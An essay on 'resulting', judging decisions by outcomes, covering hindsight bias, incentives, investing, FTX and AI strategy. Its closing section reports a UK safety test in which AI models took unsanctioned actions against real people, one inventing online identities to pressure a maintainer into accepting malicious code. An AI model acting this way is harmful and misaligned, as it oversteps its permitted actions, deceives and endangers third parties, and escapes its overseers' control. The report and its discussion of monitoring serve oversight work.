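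In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Hedden argues that few cases are like this. A judge may have all the decision maker's evidence and still be unsure what it supported. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If he then hears that an exposed person got the cancer, he should become more confident in the first version. He has learned something about what the old data supported, although the data have not changed.

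Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, reaches a similar conclusion about predictions. Suppose a fan studies the evidence and expects a basketball star to stay with his team, but the star leaves. Learning beforehand that an excellent reasoner with the same evidence expected the star to stay should have made the fan more confident that he would. The same relation holds in reverse, so the star's departure is some evidence that an excellent reasoner would not have expected him to stay. Critics can object that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supported and would learn nothing more about that from the outcome. Hedden doubts this, but the objection matters little in practice because juries and company boards are not perfect reasoners.

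So a judge should ignore the outcome only after learning both what the decision maker knew and how strongly that knowledge supported the choice. A judge can learn both in roulette, but seldom in a merger or a difficult diagnosis. Hedden's argument therefore doesn't justify rating gambles on a fair roulette wheel by their results, as some students did, since they knew the odds exactly. He also grants that people can shift their opinions too far after learning an outcome, but he suggests that hiding outcomes from jurors may make their verdicts less accurate. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2021), however, describes the distortion from hindsight bias in criminal courts as probably large, and recommends that courts consider the more promising ways of reducing it.

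### Blame as a deterrent

Judging a decision is different from rewarding or punishing the person who made it, because rewards and punishments also affect what people do next. Baron and Hershey note that punishing worse harm more severely can set a clearer precedent, even when everyone knows what the decision maker knew.

MacIver defends hindsight bias on similar grounds. Near his parents' home, a small side road joins the main road just after a nearly blind bend. Signs tell drivers to slow to 25 mph, but the bend is easy to take at 60, and in many years he has seen a car join from the side road only two or three times. He argues that a single driver who weighs the inconvenience of slowing down against the tiny chance of a crash could reasonably take the bend at 60. But if every driver does the same, pulling out of the side road is "basically a death sentence". Because people find it hard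 to work out what would happen if everyone copied them, MacIver proposes a shortcut, which is to treat anyone who causes an unlikely harm as if they should have seen it coming, and punish them. He admits that this is probably unfair to the driver who crashes, but thinks it is also unfair to die because everyone else judged the risk acceptable.

The fast driver's choice is harder to justify than MacIver suggests. Suppose that taking the bend at 60 saves ten seconds and adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone with 40 years left to live. The expected loss is a millionth of 40 years, or about 21 minutes. A driver who valued a stranger's time as much as his own would therefore slow down without considering what other drivers do. If 3,000 cars a day took the bend at 60, they would kill about one person a year, but the time saved would grow in the same proportion. Adding up the drivers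 makes the harm easier to see but doesn't change whether it outweighs the time saved. The driver speeds because he keeps the ten seconds while someone else bears much of the risk, or because he treats a very small risk as zero.

Both are good reasons to penalise him, but neither requires believing that the crash was predictable. A law can make drivers pay for the harm they cause without deciding how foreseeable it was. The police can also fine people for driving past the sign at 60, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If each fast pass has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and a life is valued at $5 million, the expected harm is $5 per pass. Fining one speeding driver in twenty $100 costs them the same amount on average. Drivers who ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone may still notice a one-in-twenty risk of a fine, and the penalty no longer falls entirely on the few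 who hurt someone.

### Paying for results

A fine of this kind works only if someone can see the risky act. Employers face a similar problem. According to Social Science Space, an employer who could monitor an employee perfectly would reward the work itself, but often she can observe only the result. In 1979, the economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell separately showed that the best contract links pay to every outcome that might carry information about what the employee did, according to the Nobel Prize (2018) website. These can include outcomes the employee can't influence. For example, a manager's pay might depend partly on rival firms' share prices, because a fall across the whole industry is probably not the manager's fault.

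Paying for results is more practical when care makes a large difference to the chance of success, as the success rates from the earlier example show. Suppose being careful takes the manager $3,000 worth of effort. If care raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, a success bonus of $10,000 is just enough to make it worthwhile, since 30% of $10,000 is $3,000. If care raises the chance only from 50% to 52%, the bonus has to be $150,000, and a manager who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept the gamble.

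Under the $10,000 contract, a careful manager still misses the bonus one time in five. The employer may be quite sure that he was careful, because she designed the contract to give him a reason to be. She withholds the money anyway, since a guaranteed bonus would remove that reason. Paying for results can therefore make sense even when the result doesn't change anyone's opinion of the decision.

Rewarding outcomes can also distort what people do. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, recount that H. J. Heinz once paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his own research moved from a narrow focus on pay for performance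 towards models in which employees have several tasks and firms also use incentives other than money.

### "Good process, bad luck"

Judging people only by their process lets anyone who fails claim to have decided well and been unlucky. Bronfman accepts that people whose predictions fail may be right to say this, but by his argument the failure still counts somewhat against them. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that rules about process in intelligence agencies turn into rituals. Analysts may then try to convince their superiors that they are rigorous instead of trying to understand the world.

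Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested the two approaches in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both, or neither. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a given date, and could revise their probabilities over time. The accuracy group forecast better than the process group, although both received the same guidelines, and the gap grew during the tournament. The process group was better at sharing knowledge that helped other people forecast. People held accountable for both forecast better than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

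Most earlier experiments favoured judging people by their process, but they usually lasted a single session and used tasks in which good methods led fairly reliably to good results. The tournament is better evidence about uncertain work that people do for months. It also suited judging by results, because forecasters answered many questions and could learn from the answers. A company that makes one large acquisition every ten years has no comparable record, so Chang and colleagues' findings don't show that it should judge its executives by how the last one went.

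Some financial firms combine the two approaches by limiting the risks that traders may take and rewarding profits within those limits. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a trader at such a firm can lose his job for making "too much money" if he broke the limits to do it. A trader who loses money within the limits can defend himself against a charge of recklessness. This arrangement works only if someone inspects profitable trades as well as losing ones.

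When no one saw the decision being made, a bad outcome can be a reason to ask for records. Wittlin argues that allowing outcomes as evidence in court gives defendants a reason to produce any better evidence they have of what they knew and did. Similarly, a manager who wrote down the options and the odds beforehand can support a claim of bad luck. If a manager should have such records and offers none, the bad outcome deserves more weight.

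## How investors, rationalists, effective altruists and AI strategists use the idea

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies and may wait ten years or more to learn how an investment turned out. They have to review their decisions long before then, which made them a natural audience for Duke.

Duke's influence is easiest to trace at First Round Capital, which invests in early-stage start-ups. One of its partners heard her discuss resulting on a podcast and read *Thinking in Bets*, and the firm then took her on to improve how it chooses investments. When First Round announced her role three years later, it credited her with scoring guides for decisions, methods for reducing bias and better records for later reviews. The partner writes that the effect on the firm's decisions is "already clear" but gives no figures. Investment returns are unlikely to be the basis for this claim, since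 the firm says in the same announcement that feedback sometimes takes decades. In *Imagine If with Josh Kopelman*, a podcast episode from the Alliance for Decision Education, a non-profit she co-founded, Duke says she has worked on the firm's process for more than five years. The Alliance still lists long feedback loops among the main problems discussed in the episode.

Even a whole fund's returns can be weak evidence of how good the firm is. Suppose one in 20 of a good firm's investments becomes a huge success, compared with one in 30 of a mediocre firm's. After 20 investments, the good firm has a 36% chance of having had no huge success, and the mediocre firm has a 51% chance. Someone who started with even odds on which kind of firm it was, and then saw 20 investments without a huge success, should still think there is a 41% chance that the firm is good.

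In the podcast by Duke and colleagues, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, objected that "we don't get paid in process, we get paid in outcomes". Duke answered that managers have to tell their staff that good outcomes come from good process. Otherwise employees will choose whatever protects them from blame.

Andreessen's firm also keeps what he calls a shadow portfolio. For each investment it makes, it also tracks a comparable deal that it nearly made. Duke suggested adding a random sample of the companies it turns down immediately, since it rejects 99 for every one it backs. She said that any single refusal comes with a reasonable explanation, so excessive caution shows up only across many refusals. Andreessen pointed out that the deals his firm declined may be riskier, and riskier investments should earn more on average, so a shadow portfolio that does better doesn't prove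 that the firm chose badly.

Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, learned Duke's central idea, that nobody can tell the quality of a decision from its outcome, as a 17-year-old student in 1963. He got it from C. Jackson Grayson's book on how oil and gas companies make drilling decisions. Marks (2020) says that rereading Duke's book on holiday prompted him to write *You Bet!*, a memo to his clients that quotes her at length.

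Marks adds a point about price. A bettor needs to know who is likely to win, but also whether the odds are fair. He gives an example from backgammon, where a player who is ahead may offer to double the stake from $5 to $10. The opponent must then give up and lose $5, or play on for $10. An opponent with a 30% chance of winning should play on, because the expected result is

0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $10 = −$4.

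Playing on loses $4 on average, which is better than a certain loss of $5, and it is the right choice whenever the chance of winning exceeds 25%. Yet this player will lose seven times out of ten, and each loss will be twice as large as the loss from giving up. Anyone who judged the choice by its usual result would call it a mistake.

Marks also argues from his own career. In 1968 his employer, like many banks, was buying the "Nifty Fifty", the most admired companies in America. He says that anyone who bought those shares that year and held them for five years lost almost everything. In 1978 he began running a fund of bonds from America's least creditworthy companies. About 4% of them by value defaulted each year, but he made money steadily because the bonds were so cheap. His advice about price is sound, but he is supporting it with two outcomes. The fifty shares fell in the same crash, so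 they are closer to one failure than to fifty separate ones.

A five-year record can mislead investors. In *Why We Make the Wrong Decisions*, an interview with Duke, the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy describes a strategy of buying the 50 companies whose sales had grown fastest. Over one five-year period it earned three times as much as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but over nearly 50 years it did worse than Treasury bills, which are about the safest investment there is.

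Marks quotes Duke's estimate that a very good poker player is still behind after eight hours more than 40% of the time. If the figure is exactly 40% and results follow a bell curve, the player needs about 42 such sessions before the chance of being behind falls to 5%. An investor with a similar edge who makes four comparable decisions a year would need more than ten years to reach the same point.

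### Statisticians and rationalists

In June 2026, Mark Otto brought Duke's word to statisticians in a column for Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. He compares resulting to confusing two ways of estimating a quantity that changes over time. A forecast for a given day uses only data from before that day, while a smoothed estimate also uses later data. If the quantity suddenly jumps, the forecasts stay near the old level for a while, but the smoothed curve starts rising before the jump because it includes data from after it. Someone who criticises a decision in hindsight is comparing a forecast with the smoothed curve. Otto cites Duke and works with the Alliance for Decision Education, so his column is better evidence of the reach of her network than of independent interest among statisticians.

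Rationalists, the community that grew up around the website LessWrong, had been discussing biases and probabilities for years before Duke's book. *Annie Duke's Thinking in Bets*, a review from December 2020, concludes that the book offers no new ideas to readers who know that community's writing. This is compatible with MacIver's praise for the book as an accessible manual, since people who already know a subject learn little from even a good introduction.

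The reviewer's main complaint is that the book doesn't keep the promise in its subtitle, *Making Smarter Decisions When You Don't Have All the Facts*, because it doesn't explain how to tell whether the available facts are enough or how to get more. The only advice the reviewer found on separating luck from skill was to treat the split as another bet and ask whether the result would happen again.

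Duke had given a partial answer on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast the year before. She imagines someone who thinks option A has a 60% chance of working out, B 25% and C 15%. Before choosing A, this person should ask whether anything they could find out would change their choice. A fact that only moved A from 60% to 57% would not be worth looking for. The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much research is worth. Suppose success is worth $100,000, and a $5,000 study has a 10% chance of revealing that A cannot work. If it did, the person would switch to B, which is worth $25,000 on average. The study is therefore worth 10% of $25,000, or $2,500, which is less than it costs.

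Duke's 2024 interview with Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking shows how close she is to the rationalists, since both want people to state probabilities and calculate expected values. She also uses resulting to explain why people take so long over small choices. They expect to blame themselves if the choice turns out badly, so they keep looking for a certainty they can't have. Greenberg recalled a highly paid lawyer who spent 90 unhappy minutes deciding how to use a $30 gift certificate. Duke suggests asking of each option, "If this were the only one available, would I be happy with it?" If several options pass, the differences between them are probably too small to detect, so it's fine to choose by flipping a coin.

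### FTX and the bet with other people's money

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. Its members often reason in expected values, and many accept that a project with a small chance of a large benefit can be worth funding even though it will probably fail. The collapse of FTX tested the limits of that reasoning. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. It went bankrupt in November 2022, after its leaders used customers' deposits to prop up Alameda Research, his trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

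Duke's coin example shows one problem with defending the use of FTX customers' deposits as a good bet that lost. Suppose a man takes $1,000 from a neighbour without asking and stakes it on the coin at two to one. If he wins, he puts back the $1,000 and keeps $2,000. If he loses, the neighbour's money is gone. The bet gains $500 on average, but this is an average gain of $1,000 for him minus an average loss of $500 for the neighbour. FTX's customers were in the neighbour's position. They had no share in the winnings and had not agreed to the risk, since the exchange's terms of service ruled out using their deposits in this way.

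The defence would fail even if the odds had been excellent and the customers had stood to gain, because Bankman-Fried knowingly deceived people and took their money. The decision would have been just as bad if Alameda's trades had recovered and nobody had noticed. Judging decisions separately from outcomes means condemning people who cheated and got away with it, as well as defending people who chose well but were unlucky.

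William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the movement and had advised FTX's charitable fund without pay, condemned the conduct on these grounds within days. He did not yet know for certain what had happened and promised to apologise if he was wrong. He wrote that if FTX's leaders had misused deposits, they had abandoned the movement's principles of honesty, integrity and respect for ordinary moral constraints, and he did not discuss whether the trades had been good bets.

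Other effective altruists disagreed about whether expected value alone could support MacAskill's conclusion. Some argued that someone who cares only about total wellbeing, and who thinks advanced AI may soon endanger everyone, would have to approve of fraud that paid for AI safety research. Others replied that fraud destroys the trust such a person needs to do any good, and that this harm grows with the stakes. Unlike MacAskill's firm constraint, this reply makes honesty depend on an estimate of the chance of getting caught, which a fraudster is likely to get wrong.

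The movement's own decision to trust Bankman-Fried is harder to judge. After the collapse, members listed what they had known or could have found out. About half of Alameda's staff had left at the same time in its early days, some with concerns about his business ethics. FTX's compliance chief had been recorded in 2008 discussing how to hide the source of cheating at an online poker site, and the recording became public in 2013. But professional investors had missed the fraud too. Early in 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' money that year at 1%.

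Someone who put the chance of fraud at 1%, then learned of two independent warning signs, each five times as likely at a fraudulent firm as at an honest one, should have raised the estimate to about 20%. But the people who listed the warning signs already knew which donor to look at. One member objected that blaming the movement for not investigating FTX was itself hindsight bias, because many other scandals were equally plausible beforehand and nobody could have investigated them all.

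That objection works against the claim that members should have foreseen this particular fraud, but it does not excuse their dependence on one man. They knew that his fortune made up a large share of the money pledged to their causes, and they had let him become a public face of the movement. Even a 1% annual chance of default would come to nearly 10% over ten years. Without predicting fraud, members could have asked for an independent audit of any very large donor, or accepted his money but not promoted him.

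### One hand of poker

*We need to stop "resulting"*, a post on a personal blog, cites Duke and applies her term to companies that adopt AI tools. In one example, a chatbot disappoints a customer and the managers decide that they were wrong to use AI. In another, they see a promising demonstration and want to replace all their employees. In both cases the managers overreact to a single result, but a company can easily collect more. If a bad chatbot fails in 5% of conversations and a good one in 1%, 500 conversations will produce about 25 failures with the bad one and about 5 with the good one, so the managers can tell which they have.

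*Playing in the dark* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds its argument on a difference between poker and the arrival of advanced AI: nobody can repeat the latter hundreds of times. The essay starts from poker, as Duke does, but doesn't mention her or use the word "resulting". According to the essay, a strong professional's edge over a merely competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. So even in a game with perfect scoring, players struggle to learn which of their habits make money.

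The essay argues that steering AI is even harder, because humanity gets only one hand. World events are also less predictable than cards, and even the best forecasters do little better than chance when looking a few years ahead. Many of the problems are political, so people disagree about what would count as winning. The essay gives the example of the Vietnam War, when US defense secretary Robert McNamara brought in brilliant young analysts who watched casualty figures and kill ratios improve while the US was losing. The author fears that tests of AI models could mislead people in the same way.

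The essay concludes that researchers should treat apparent success or failure as weak evidence of skill or its absence. It also argues that, because nobody can tell which approach is best, the field should spread its effort over many, as a venture fund does, including some that sound wrong. The field should stick with them for years instead of reacting to every surprise.

The first conclusion follows if the comparison with poker holds, but the essay doesn't apply it consistently. It uses Vietnam to argue that putting technical experts into government is overrated, while also saying that those experts deliberated carefully at every step. This is resulting, because it judges a way of making decisions by one terrible outcome. The essay also claims that people systematically undervalue unpopular ideas. Venture capitalists can check this against decades of returns, but if results teach so little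 about AI, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the claim holds for AI.

Whether to spread effort also depends on how the bets combine. Suppose ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of making AI safe, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is about 65%, which is better than putting all the effort into a single approach with a 30% chance. But if safety requires every major developer to avoid a disastrous mistake, one developer's failure can undo the others' success. A venture fund also can't lose more than it invests, whereas a misguided AI policy can hurt people who had no part in choosing it.

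### What else could show that a process is good

If results are such weak evidence, people need another way to tell good methods from bad ones. Rationalists have often said that the best methods are the ones that win. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), the AI safety researchers Clifton and DiGiovanni examine what "winning" could mean and find that no version of it does much to show which methods are best. They approach the problem through the theory of rational choice and don't cite Duke.

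Winning can mean avoiding choices that are certain to leave a person worse off. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, has spent $1.20 to receive $1. People can avoid this by betting on consistent probabilities, which here means that the chances they give to rain and to dry weather add up to 100%. But a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance can both be consistent, so consistency isn't enough to decide which to believe.

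Winning could also mean doing well in the long run, by trying strategies and keeping the ones that work. That requires many attempts and a way to see the results. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that people working on AI have neither, because some mistakes would be permanent and researchers can observe only stand-ins for the outcomes they care about.

A third possibility is to trust whatever has worked before. The two researchers accept that a track record can be useful, but only if there is reason to think the same causes will operate again. Gut feeling, for example, works fairly well for judging people's character but poorly for picking shares. Finally, some people reject a method because its answers seem absurd, such as that nobody can tell whether trying to help the distant future does any good. The researchers reply that, for someone who judges actions by their consequences, an unwelcome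 answer is not evidence that the method leads to bad consequences.

They conclude that people must also rely on principles they accept for reasons other than performance, such as preferring simpler explanations. Where those principles don't settle a question, they favour suspending judgement and admit this may leave altruists with no idea what to do.

Their argument is a problem for Duke as well as for the rationalists. She can say her habits work in poker because players see thousands of hands. First Round has to assume that the same habits work when choosing start-ups, and an AI strategist has to make a larger assumption. The assumption is easier to defend for questions that resolve soon. Chang and colleagues' tournament found that forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process. That is a reason to keep score on AI questions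 that resolve within months, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by spring. It offers much less guidance on judging which research programme will matter in twenty years.

### AI decisions without visible harm

A recent safety test illustrates how to judge a decision that did no visible harm, though the people involved don't appear to have described it in Duke's terms.

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Nobody had told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* says the models took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such cases in 122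 attempts, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

AISI called the test "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, even though it ended well. That was a better judgement than one based on the result, because the good outcome depended on the vigilance of a stranger, which the testers had not arranged. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticises the lack of monitoring. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defends the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice"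 but agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. The decisions to allow internet access and not to watch closely therefore deserve different grades, although they led to the same outcome.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and that it searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic ran a similar search after four other incidents in its own testing. It flagged 9.2 million records for closer review and found no further cases as serious. Both searches follow Duke's advice to examine apparent successes as closely as failures.

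How to judge the model is a separate question. Its choice was less alarming if it believed the maintainer was fictional than if it knew he was real. AISI was not sure how far the model had understood this.

A decision not to release a model is harder still to judge by its result. If a company shelves a new model because it failed safety tests, the company sees the lost sales, but nobody can observe what harm, if any, the decision prevented. If releasing the model carried a 2% chance of a serious accident, a company that released it would see no such accident 49 times out of 50 and might conclude that the worries were exaggerated.

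Outsiders can still ask what the company knew, such as how well its tests predict behaviour in real use, and whether it set the standard before the model failed to meet it. The company could learn more by continuing to test the shelved model, much as Andreessen's firm follows the deals it declined. If better tests showed that the warning signs were false alarms, that would be some evidence that the standard was too strict.
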